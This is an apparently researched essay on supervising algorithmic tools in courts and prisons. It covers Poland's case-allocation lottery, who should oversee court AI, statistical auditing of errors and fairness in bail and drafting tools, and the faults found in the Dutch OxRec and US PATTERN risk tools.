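In the courts, a public defenders' office could bring such an appeal, since it sees hundreds of defendants scored by the same tool. *Ewert*, the Canadian case about prison risk tools, came close to being one, though it reopened no past decisions. A programme-wide appeal would help the people already affected more if winning it also reopened their cases.

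### The work, from first proposal to reopened cases

These proposals cover different parts of the work. Suppose a court service wants a language model to draft rulings in disputes over rental deposits.

The service first has to decide whether such disputes are suitable for the tool. It might exclude cases about whether scratches on a floor are ordinary wear, which is a matter of judgment, and keep those about whether a tenant paid the deposit, which is usually a narrow question. This step produces a written justification that compares the tool with other ways to reduce the backlog, such as hiring more clerks.

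If the rulings took effect without a judge, the service would also need a law. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI based automation* that the legal basis should determine in some detail what an automated system can do. Officials then could not extend the software from deposits to evictions without going back to the legislature.

The next step is to set the tool's goals and error limits. A draft might wrongly deny a tenant 800 euros, or wrongly order a landlord to pay it. Somebody has to decide whether these mistakes are equally bad and how many of each the court will accept. These are value judgments, so the court service should not leave them to engineers. The court service also needs to know how often judges err without the tool. If they get 6 percent of these cases wrong, a process that gets 3 percent wrong would be an improvement. The court service should publish the limits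 as an error policy. Without one, it will probably end up with the supplier's standards, since the AI Act lets suppliers choose the thresholds for their own tests.

Testing should cover the software alone and then judges using it, with some errors planted in the drafts. The vendor should not choose the test cases, because it could tune the product to pass them. The test report should identify the exact version tested and describe the failures as well as the average score. A good average could hide worse drafts for tenants with poor German, for instance.

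The approval decision should name the approved version, the types of case it may handle, the settings and the official responsible. Vendors often update language models, so an approval that names only "the drafting assistant" could cover a new model that nobody at the court has tested. The decision should also include a response to public comments and an expiry date.

Once the tool is in use, supervisors have to monitor both the software and the judges. Green recommends tracking overrides for racial disparities and checking whether staff still feel responsible for their decisions. Galetta and Hofmann want detailed reasons for each decision, especially about the information and data behind it, partly because regular monitoring can be based on those reasons. For deposit disputes, the record might show which documents the model read and what the judge changed. Supervisors would publish the results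 in a regular report.

Supervisors also need the power to suspend the tool. The error policy should define the triggers for suspension in advance, since people who have spent years on a project will find reasons to keep it running. A suspension order should include the reason, the start date and the fixes required of the vendor. The court needs another way to decide cases during a suspension. If it has cut the staff who used to draft the rulings, suspending the tool would create a backlog, so supervisors may hesitate to do it.

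The last step is to reopen past cases if a fault affected them. Suppose the model applied an outdated time limit for three months. The supervisors can search the records, list the affected rulings and notify the parties. They should not change the rulings themselves, because that would make them judges in those cases. Judges would have to reconsider the rulings, probably under a special law, since courts normally treat a judgment as final once the time for appeal has passed. This step produces a list of affected cases, the notices and a new ruling in each case that needs one.

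### Poland's lottery for judges

Each of these steps gives somebody influence over rulings, which creates a problem for judicial independence. Nobody outside a case, including ministers and senior judges, may tell a judge how to decide it. Gentile, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, warns that courts which automate their work are exposed to the "ordering power of technology". MediaLaws' *The Efficiency Paradox of Judicial AI* similarly warns that tools bought for efficiency risk subtly moving power from judges to technical infrastructure. Poland provides a more concrete example, although the software there only chooses which judge gets a case.

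Since January 2018, a justice ministry program has allocated cases in Poland's ordinary courts. Article 47a of the law on those courts requires the allocation to be random within each category of case. Random allocation should protect judicial independence, because a court president can't simply give a sensitive case to a friendly judge. But the article allows a judge's share of cases to be reduced for several reasons, such as an administrative post or work on another category of case. Under Article 22a, the court's president decides which division each judge works in and how they take part in the allocation. A 2017 reform gave the justice minister much more discretion in appointing those presidents.

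Suppose a division has four judges with equal shares, each with a 25 percent chance of getting a new case. The president gives two of them other duties and halves their shares. If the lottery follows the shares, the other two judges now have a 33 percent chance each, and together they will get two-thirds of new cases instead of half. In a division with 3,000 new cases a year, this would move 500 cases to them, even though the lottery is still random and nobody has told a judge how to rule.

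For years, outsiders could not check how the program worked. The ministry refused to give the algorithm to the ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court held that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry then published a description. When the program was introduced, the justice minister was also the prosecutor general, so the head of the prosecution service was in charge of the software that chose judges for criminal trials. Defendants had no good way to rule out that someone had rigged the lottery, though this arrangement doesn't prove that anyone did.

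The minister's control over the rules also outlasted that government. In autumn 2025 Waldemar Żurek, a justice minister from the opposing political camp, changed them by regulation. In cases with three professional judges, the lottery would choose only the judge who leads the case, and the head of the division would name the other two. Such a change gives a court official influence over who decides the case, though a minister may have good practical reasons for it, since random panels can be hard to schedule.

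### Can a setting steer thousands of rulings?

Poland's program affects who decides a case, but a setting in a bail or drafting tool can affect the decision itself. Suppose 2,000 defendants a year in the mid-Atlantic city score just below the bail tool's threshold for recommending detention, and an official lowers the threshold to include them. If this cut their release rate by the nearly 14 percentage points that researchers found at the existing threshold, about 280 fewer people would be released each year. The official would not have instructed any judge, and each judge could honestly say that the decision was her own.

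This is a serious objection to system-level supervision, because anyone who can correct a tool can also steer its results. However, legal systems already let legislatures influence thousands of rulings at once through statutes, and appeal courts through precedents. Statutes and precedents are public, and the parties to a case can argue about what they mean and whether they apply.

Changes to settings could meet similar conditions. Supervisors could publish each change in advance, with reasons, and apply it to a whole category of future cases. They could also record which version of the tool contributed to each ruling. A party could then argue that a setting is based on a misreading of the law, and a judge could refuse to follow it in that case. Settings that depend on how the law is interpreted, such as how to calculate a time limit, should follow legislation and court rulings. Engineers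 could control technical settings, such as how long the system keeps its logs. Some settings are hard to classify. For example, the order in which a summary presents the two sides' arguments looks technical but could influence the reader. Judges should therefore help decide which settings need their approval.

These conditions don't remove the problem entirely. A lawyer can argue against a precedent because the judge has to cite it, but a judge may not notice how much a recommendation has influenced her. Supervisors therefore need to measure how rulings shift after each change to the settings. Leaving the settings alone would not make judges independent of them, because somebody chose the original ones. If no public body controls the settings, the vendor probably will.

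### Ministry, judicial council, regulator or a mixture

Countries have given these powers to different bodies. The table compares four options.

| Body | Independence | Skill | Access to the vendor's code | Answerability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | Weak, because it belongs to the government, which is often a party in court | Can hire engineers and manage large contracts | Good if the contract requires it | Direct, through parliament and elections |
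| Judicial council | Stronger, if politicians don't control its membership | Knows how courts work but may lack engineers | Poor if the ministry signs the contract | Indirect |
| Outside regulator | Separate from the ministry and the courts, if the law protects it | Can specialise in testing software but may not know court work | Good if the law lets it demand the code | Through public reports and legal challenges |
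| Mixed body | Depends on who has the votes and vetoes | Broadest | Depends on the powers of its members | Unclear unless each member has a defined task |

Italy's justice ministry currently authorises the AI tools that courts use. This means voters can hold the ministry responsible, but the Polish example shows the danger of letting a ministry control the settings as well.

Brazil relies on its National Council of Justice. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares judicial AI in Brazil, China and the United States, and attributes Brazil's lead to strong central governance. A central council can set one standard for many courts, but a council that promotes AI has a reason to report that the technology works. Councils can also lose their independence. In Poland, a 2017 law let parliament choose the judges who sit on the national judicial council.

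An outside regulator has no such stake in the project, but the law limits what it can examine. The GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process data when they act in their judicial capacity. The AI Act lets regulators see a high-risk tool's source code in limited circumstances, but they may not interfere with judicial independence. A regulator could therefore test a drafting tool without being allowed to question the judge who used the draft.

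Spain's national technical committee has members from the justice ministry, the judicial council, the prosecution service and regional governments. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for AI in courts also call for governance by several groups, and for systems that people can audit (listed in Palmirani, 2026). But members of a mixed body can blame each other. Including prosecutors also gives one side in criminal cases more say over the tools, unless defence lawyers have an equal say.

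A mixed arrangement seems best for courts, with powers divided among separate bodies rather than shared by one committee. The ministry could pay for the software and negotiate the contract, including access to the code. A body led by judges could decide which errors are acceptable, approve settings that affect rulings and suspend a tool. Only judges could change a ruling, but an outside auditor could test the software and publish the results without permission from the ministry or the judge-led body.

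This would be slower than leaving everything to a ministry, and urgent repairs would need a faster procedure with review afterwards. But it would have prevented much of the trouble in Poland. The ministry could have paid for the servers without controlling the lottery, and an auditor could have rerun past draws from the logged shares and random numbers to check that each case went to the right judge.

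## How can a supervisor measure errors and unequal treatment across thousands of cases?

An outside auditor who tests a court's software has to decide what counts as an error before counting any. With a bail score, auditors usually compare the tool's predictions with what people did after release. Suppose a tool sorts 100 released defendants into high and low risk, and the court later checks whom the police arrested again. (The numbers are invented.)

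| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled high risk** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Labelled low risk** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 15 people labelled high risk who had no new arrest are false positives, and the 15 labelled low risk who had one are false negatives. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool labelled high risk, which is 15 out of 50, or 30 percent. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool labelled low risk, which is also 30 percent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who had a new arrest, which is 35 out of 50, or 70 percent. A defendant who knows she will behave cares about the FPR, while a judge looking at a high-risk label wants to know the PPV.

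Overall accuracy, here 70 percent, can mislead when the outcome is rare. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) analysed 90,732 Pennsylvania cases in which about 3.8 percent of defendants failed to appear in court. A program that predicted every defendant would appear would have been right about 96 percent of the time but useless, because it would have missed everyone who failed to appear.

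Some tools give a probability instead of a label. Such a tool is well calibrated if, among the people it gives a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated without separating higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

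Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a probability into a label. A lower threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a false negative costs anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Depending on the estimate a court used, the same predictions could produce very different bail systems. To minimise the total cost of errors, the court would label anyone with a risk above about 28 percent as high risk if it used the lowest estimate, and anyone above about 6 percent if it used 15 times.

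The same terms apply to rulings. In a dispute over a rental deposit, a draft ruling that wrongly orders the landlord to pay is a false positive, and one that wrongly rejects the tenant's claim is a false negative.

### A gap that no single judge would notice

Suppose the drafting tool gets 8 percent of cases wrong for tenants with poor German and 4 percent wrong for everyone else. A judge who sees 60 tenants from the first group in a year can expect about five errors, compared with two or three at a 4 percent rate. That difference could easily be luck, since about one judge in eleven would get five or more errors in 60 cases even at the lower rate. This also assumes the judge recognises every error, which the research on bail judges gives little reason to expect.

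To detect the gap reliably, an auditor needs an audit sample of about 550 cases from each group. The calculation relies on two conventions. At 5 percent significance, the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the groups' error rates are really the same. At 80 percent power, the auditor has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The number of cases per group is then approximately:

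(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96] ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two conventions. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take many cases to detect. Telling 6 percent from 4 percent would take about 1,860 cases per group.

The auditor should sample cases from the two groups separately. If tenants with poor German bring 5 percent of the cases, a simple random sample would need about 11,000 cases to include 550 of theirs. Separate sampling is possible only if the court records something that identifies the group, such as a request for an interpreter.

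Some groups are too small to test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be to show that it receives unfavourable decisions more often than other people. If 90 percent of the whole population gets an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before the difference is statistically significant. Groups that small are common when an auditor combines characteristics, such as young women of one nationality. The paper also criticises fixed cut-offs, which treat a gap among ten people the same as a gap among 10,000. An auditor who tests 40 groups at the 5 percent significance level should also expect about two false alarms, even if the software treats every group alike.

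In very large samples, by contrast, even a gap too small to matter much can be statistically significant. With a million cases in each group, chance would not plausibly explain the difference between error rates of 4.0 and 4.1 percent, but a court might reasonably have more urgent faults to fix. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore separates statistically detectable disparities from those that are unacceptable in practice. The auditor needs to know the largest acceptable gap in advance, and the court's published error policy is the natural place to state it. Otherwise a critic can present a trivial gap in a huge sample as proof of discrimination, or a vendor can dismiss a large gap as "not significant" because the sample was small.

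### What a clean sample is worth

If an auditor re-examines 300 random cases and finds no errors, the software may still make some. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. So the auditor can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by *n*. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody reported during a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 cases involved tenants with poor German, the upper limit for them is about 10 percent, which is too high to be reassuring.

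A low error rate can still affect many people. North Rhine-Westphalia's payment-order court handled about 1.8 million cases in 2025, so an error rate of 1 percent would mean 18,000 wrong orders. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1 percent, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If court reviewers notice only half of all errors, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper limit of about 2 percent on the error rate. That limit applies only to the software version used in those cases.

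### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, which statisticians call predictive parity. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of the defendants and showed that both findings were correct. The disparity in error rates followed directly from predictive parity because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

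Two invented groups illustrate the conflict. Group A is the 100 defendants in the first table. Group B is another 100 defendants, 30 of whom had a new arrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 50 | 30 |
| High risk, new arrest | 35 | 21 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 15 | 9 |
| PPV | 35 of 50 = 70% | 21 of 30 = 70% |
| FNR | 15 of 50 = 30% | 9 of 30 = 30% |
| FPR | 15 of 50 = 30% | 9 of 70 = about 13% |

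People labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who reoffend in each. But among people with no new arrest, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to have been labeled high-risk.

An identity connects these figures, where *p* is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

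In group A, half the people are arrested again, and the tool correctly labels 70 percent of them high-risk, which is 35 percent of the group. With a PPV of 70 percent, there are 30 wrong labels for every 70 correct ones, so the tool wrongly labels another 15 percent of the group high-risk. Since half the group has no new arrest, the false positive rate is 15 percent divided by 50 percent, or 30 percent. In group B, the base rate is 30 percent, and the same steps give a false positive rate of about 13 percent. Two groups with the same PPV and FNR but different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the high-risk label is never wrong.

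Officials can close the gap in false positive rates only by making the tool worse in another way. They could reduce group A's rate to 13 percent and keep the PPV at 70 percent, but the tool would then miss 70 percent of the people in group A who reoffend instead of 30 percent. Or they could wrongly label 12 more people in group B high-risk. That would raise group B's false positive rate to 30 percent, the same as group A's, without helping anyone in group A, and only half of the people labeled high-risk in group B would reoffend.

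How much the gap matters depends on what the court uses the label for. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in treatment is that penalty multiplied by the gap in error rates. If the label added 60 days in jail, people in group A who would not have reoffended would spend, on average, about 10 more days in jail than similar people in group B. If the label only triggered text reminders about court dates, false positives would do little harm, and the court should worry more about people who needed a reminder and didn't get one.

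Validation studies often report only one measure of fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies, which found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of the studies found lower validity for defendants of colour. Because the review relied on predictive parity, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that other measures might have led to a different assessment.

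Calculation alone cannot determine which measure should take priority. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Statisticians can work out how each choice would affect each group, but a public body should make the choice and explain it. When a tool affects liberty, the legislature has the best claim to decide, since the choice determines who bears the risk of being jailed unnecessarily. For smaller matters, the judge-led body that sets the error policy could decide after public comment and within discrimination law. If a contract requires only a "fair" tool, the choice is left to the vendor. For detention, there is a good case for publishing all the measures but setting a firm limit on the false positive rate, because false positives are people who may be detained unnecessarily.

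### How would the people in jail have behaved?

The tables above cover only released defendants, because nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared in court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it occurs well beyond criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

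In the Pennsylvania data, only 0.01 percent of the defendants whom judges denied bail failed to appear, typically because of something extreme such as escape or death. A program that took these records at face value would learn that the people judges considered too risky to release are the most reliable of all. Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling such cases:

- keep the record as it is, as if detained people would have appeared anyway
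- assume that all of them would have failed to appear
- leave them out
- leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants

Each approach relies on an assumption that nobody can verify, and the choice of approach changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. Relying on such an assumption also makes a score harder for a defendant to challenge than a missed court date in her record, because nobody can prove what a detained person would have done.

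The first two assumptions can serve as limits. Suppose a court releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of those released miss court. If the 200 in jail would all have appeared, the missed-court rate for all 1,000 is 16 percent. If none of them would have, it is 36 percent. The true rate must lie between these limits, but the range is too wide to settle most arguments.

Courts can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but random assignment of cases to judges can narrow this gap. The best-known example is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used bail cases from New York City. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants and strict judges release 800 of another 1,000. Because cases are assigned at random, the two groups of defendants should be alike. An algorithm then selects the 100 riskiest of the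 900 defendants released by the lenient judges to be jailed. The outcomes of the remaining 800 are on record and can be compared with those of the 800 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the algorithm's 800 miss court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulations suggested that the algorithm could either reduce crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7 percent or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent, while also reducing racial disparities.

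The algorithm behind these striking numbers never decided a real case, and the field trials of the PSA later showed how little difference a score may make once judges are free to depart from it. The comparison also can't show directly how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about them. It also treats the judge's task as pure prediction, which was defensible in New York, where the law limited what bail judges could consider, but would not be in sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Replacing judges with an algorithm still helped in the cases where they made systematic mistakes, but the benefit of replacing them everywhere depended on one's policy preferences.

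The same kind of variation between judges can reveal unequal treatment. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. For each race, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. By this estimate, 35 percent of white defendants and 44 percent of Black defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if judges had released them all.

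Estimating the missing outcomes let them test an algorithm modelled on the one Kleinberg and colleagues built. The algorithm had no information about race, but at the city's actual release rate it still recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because an algorithm's recommendations can be less unequal than the decisions of the judges it replaces and still be unequal.

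The result also depended on the measure. Most of the gap was among people who would have misbehaved, where white defendants were more likely to be judged safe to release. A supervisor who checked only defendants who would have behaved well would have found a significant gap only at low release rates. Leaving out detained defendants, whose outcomes were missing, would have understated the gap by only 1.2 points. Arnold and colleagues had to do the full calculation to learn this, and the error might be different in another city.

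Even a complete set of outcomes would show only whether a prediction was right, not whether the decision helped. Imai and colleagues point out that some people would reoffend with or without cash bail. A high-risk label for them counts as correct in the first table, but demanding cash does not prevent the offence. Other people would reoffend only if the judge demanded cash, so for them cash bail would cause the offence.

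### Arrests are not crimes

Most studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. The police never learn of many crimes, and the number they do learn of depends partly on how many officers a district has. Suppose 30 percent of released defendants in each of two districts commit another crime. If the police catch half of them in the more heavily policed district and 30 percent in the other, the records will show reoffending rates of 15 and 9 percent. A tool that learned from those records would give people in the first district higher scores for the same behaviour. It would still look well calibrated, because the auditor would be checking it against the same arrests.

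A larger audit sample can't fix this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear. That helps with one question in a bail hearing, but a court that also wants to predict violence has no record that is equally independent of policing. The base rates in the fairness identity have the same weakness. Part of the difference between two groups' recorded reoffending may reflect where police look for crime, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a gap in false positive rates is necessary for accuracy.

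### When judges disagree about the right answer

Many legal rulings, such as one in a dispute over scratches on a floor, are not followed by any event that shows whether they were correct. The usual substitute is another judge's opinion, which may be a poor standard. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. The cases were matched only on recorded data, so some of the disagreement may have been justified. Still, if one of these magistrates re-decided a sample of another's cases, a large share of the original rulings might look like errors.

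A blind panel is a better standard. Three judges each decide the case from the original file, without seeing the software's draft, the final ruling or each other's answers, any of which might sway them. If all three agree on an answer that differs from the ruling, the auditor records an error. If they split, the auditor records the case as one on which judges reasonably differ.

The panel also provides a baseline by showing how often judges disagree with each other. If two judges working separately disagree in 12 percent of deposit disputes, and the software disagrees with a judge in 13 percent, the software's rate is only slightly higher, though it would sound alarming on its own.

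Panels make mistakes as well, which matters most when errors are rare. Suppose the software is wrong in 4 percent of cases with two possible answers, and the panel is independently wrong in 2 percent. The auditor will record disagreements in nearly 6 percent of cases, and about a third of those disagreements will come from the panel's mistakes. The panel and the software can also be wrong together. A panel that sees only the file won't know about anything left out of it, such as a receipt that the tenant never knew to submit.

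A measured error rate depends on what counts as an error, as the US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows. *Quality review of mass adjudication* reports that, for nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the draft opinions written by the Board's judges. Because the attorneys saw the drafts, their review was not blind. The Board checks its sample for certain types of error that it has defined itself, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. It reported an accuracy rate of 94 percent, but the researchers who studied the programme concluded that this figure was inaccurate, as Medical Xpress (2019) reported. Even when cases are selected at random, a court can make its results look better by choosing a favourable definition of error.

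### Keeping some cases away from the algorithm

A court can use an audit sample to estimate how often the software errs, but not whether people would do better. To compare them, it needs recent decisions that people made without the software. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that government agencies set aside a random set of cases for people to decide manually, which they call prospective benchmarking.

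A court with 20,000 deposit disputes a year could randomly choose 5 percent of them, or 1,000 cases, for judges to decide without the tool's drafts. A blind panel could then re-decide a sample of these and a sample of the cases with drafts. Because the cases were chosen at random, a difference in error rates too large to be chance should come from the tool. Repeating this every year would also show whether the tool was getting worse as the law or the tenants changed, which a single test before launch cannot show.

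The method would also suit automated payment orders. North Rhine-Westphalia could have a *Rechtspfleger*, the court officer who handles irregular applications, examine one application in 1,000 (about 1,800 a year) before the order goes out. Creditors send no evidence with their applications, so the officer would have to ask for it. The state could use the results to estimate how many orders are for money nobody owes.

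Because a lottery would decide how the court handles each case, a tenant in the manual group might wait longer, and one in the other group might get a worse ruling. This is acceptable while there is real doubt about which process is better and every litigant keeps the usual right of appeal. The comparison should end once the results are clear, so the court should decide in advance what result would end it. The comparison can also become less informative over time, because judges who use the tool for the other 95 percent of their cases may start to follow its approach in the manual cases too, and may get out of practice at working without it. A reserved set large enough to measure the overall error rate may still contain too few people from a small group to measure the rate for that group.

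### What no average can show about one person

Suppose a risk tool passes all of these tests and gives the 22-year-old woman arrested for burglary a 30 percent risk of missing court. This means about 30 in 100 people with a record like hers would miss it, but a supervisor can't tell from the figure whether she is one of them. The figure also depends on which facts define "a record like hers". The rate might be 35 percent among people her age and 25 percent among people with one missed court date, and she belongs to both groups.

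The Houston-area study shows some of what averages leave out. Manchanda and colleagues looked for decisions that no good simple model of a magistrate could explain from the recorded data. These made up 2 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers then read the hearing records and arrest forms for a sample of these decisions. Every decision in the sample involved a mistake in the data or forms, out-of-county charges missing from the dataset, or details that the magistrate mentioned but nobody had entered in the data.

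A person who claims that the court made a mistake usually relies on facts about their own case. If auditors established that 1 percent of payment orders were for debts nobody owed, a debtor who had already repaid his loan would still have to prove the repayment, and his bank statement would be better evidence than the audit.

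## What has each form of oversight caught and missed in practice?

People checking individual decisions and people auditing whole systems have both overlooked serious faults for years. A debtor can recognise an order for a loan he has already repaid, while an auditor can find an error rate that no single debtor would suspect. Of the five examples here, only the Dutch risk tool OxRec is a judicial algorithm. The other four come from the American federal prisons, Michigan's unemployment agency, a veterans' appeals board and an Australian court. The last two involved no algorithm, but all four show who notices faults in large numbers of decisions and what happens afterwards.

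### OxRec's swapped formulas

OxRec uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years, and assigns a low, medium or high risk category. Dutch probation officers use it in every report they write to advise prosecutors and courts. They must compare the score with their own assessment and may depart from the score if they give reasons. A probation officer, a prosecutor and a judge can therefore all question a score before it affects a sentence.

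*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a 2025 investigation report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes three faults in the software that date from its introduction in 2018 and went unnoticed for years. The software used the prisoners' formula for people outside prison and vice versa, so it set the risk too high for people outside and too low for prisoners. It also gave drug problems too little weight (0.512 instead of the published formula's 0.571). Finally, it treated anyone who had spent less than six months in custody as a non-prisoner. Because the formulas were swapped, those people got the right formula by accident, and correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

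The inspectorate ran all possible combinations of inputs through the tool, with and without the faults, and estimated that removing the faults would have put about 21 percent of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one. For reoffending of any kind, the tool set the risk too low in 75 percent of the simulated cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it set the risk too high, the average error was 6.2 points. The simulation used combinations of inputs rather than real people's cases, and the inspectorate did not study how far the scores changed the probation service's advice or how courts weighed that advice, so nobody knows how many sentences would have been different.

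No defendant exposed the errors, perhaps partly because the errors made risk scores too low. A defendant whose score is too low has no reason to complain, so review on request will rarely reveal this kind of error. Prosecutors had a reason to object to low scores, but they would first have had to suspect the software.

Yet checking one file would have been enough to reveal the fault. OxRec's developers had published the formula, which the inspectorate describes as fairly simple. An officer or defence lawyer who calculated a score by hand would usually have got a different answer from the computer's. But officers had little encouragement to try. An internal podcast told them that their judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and the service did not explain the tool well enough for them to recognise when a score was less reliable.

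Supervision of the system failed too. Researchers had validated OxRec on Dutch data, but they tested the published formula, not the software the probation service installed. The service had no clear policy on further validation and had not carried out the data protection impact assessment the GDPR required.

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck also warned that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling, partly because its inputs include income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. Newspapers reported the warning, and Dekker (2020), then the minister for legal protection, answered parliamentary questions about it that August. The probation service decided that the tool did not discriminate but took no steps to measure this. Van Dijck's warning was not about the swapped formulas, but a thorough examination of the tool in 2020 might have found them five years earlier. According to the government's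 answers in Tweede Kamer (2026), the record of the lower house, using such inputs can be lawful under strict conditions, and the service is now investigating whether OxRec discriminates.

The inspectorate told the service's directors about the faults in July 2025 and published its findings in February 2026. It thought the service should suspend OxRec if it could not repair the software quickly, but the service replied that a suspension would badly disrupt its work. OxRec is nevertheless on hold. The Ministry of Justice and Security told parliament that prosecutors, courts and the prison service had been consulted on the pause, and that the aim is to bring the tool back once all the improvements are in place. The inspectorate recommended better management, regular validation and checks on the software, but it did not recommend a review of past cases.

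European law may not require much of this for some time. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system that must comply with the AI Act from 2030. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins, which determines whether the Act covers such tools.

### PATTERN and its compulsory yearly review

American law required the kind of check that OxRec lacked. PATTERN is a points system that predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend within three years of release. It is not a judicial algorithm because prison officials, rather than courts, use it. A low score still matters to prisoners because it affects whether they can use credits earned in programmes to leave prison early under supervision.

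The First Step Act of 2018, which created the tool, requires the Attorney General to review it, validate it and publish the results every year. Prisons began using version 1.2 in January 2020. In August the National Institute of Justice, the justice department's research arm, hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, and gave them the data and code behind the tool. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes a series of errors they had found by that autumn.

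Some were wrong numbers in the published scoring tables. On the scale for violent reoffending, for example, a woman with a long criminal record could get 20 points for it when the correct maximum was 10. If she had five points from other items, her total would be 25, which means medium risk, instead of 15, which means low risk. (A prisoner's final level is the higher of a general and a violent rating, so an error on one scale did not always matter.)

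Other errors dated from the tool's construction. The developers' code counted every day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme, and counted taking part in other programmes as completing them. Prisoners who had finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind, which deducts fewer points. When the consultants corrected the data and recalculated the weights, 37 of the 60 changed.

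Prison staff who scored individual prisoners had little chance of noticing any of this. Their scoring sheets also needed correcting, so checking a prisoner's total against the sheet could have confirmed a wrong score. A prisoner who checked the published table would have had the same problem.

The tool's overall accuracy did not reveal the error either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, version 1.2 had scored between 0.77 and 0.79. The corrected version scored between 0.75 and 0.79, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). As with OxRec, researchers had also tested a different version from the one officials used. The earlier figures came from the developers' own analysis, which used the correct points, unlike the version in prisons.

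PATTERN had already received more scrutiny than most such tools. The department had held two public listening sessions, and a committee of outside experts had questioned the developers at length and asked for changes. Such consultation can settle whether a tool should count a prisoner's education, but is a poor way to find a wrong number in a table. The consultants found the errors because their job was to go through the code and data.

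A provisional version that corrected the errors would have changed the risk level of 14,170 of the 130,669 prisoners in custody on 28 November 2020. Of these, 5,478 would have crossed the line between low and medium risk, which matters most for early release. The corrected version would have moved 2,893 of them from medium to low and the other 2,585 from low to medium.

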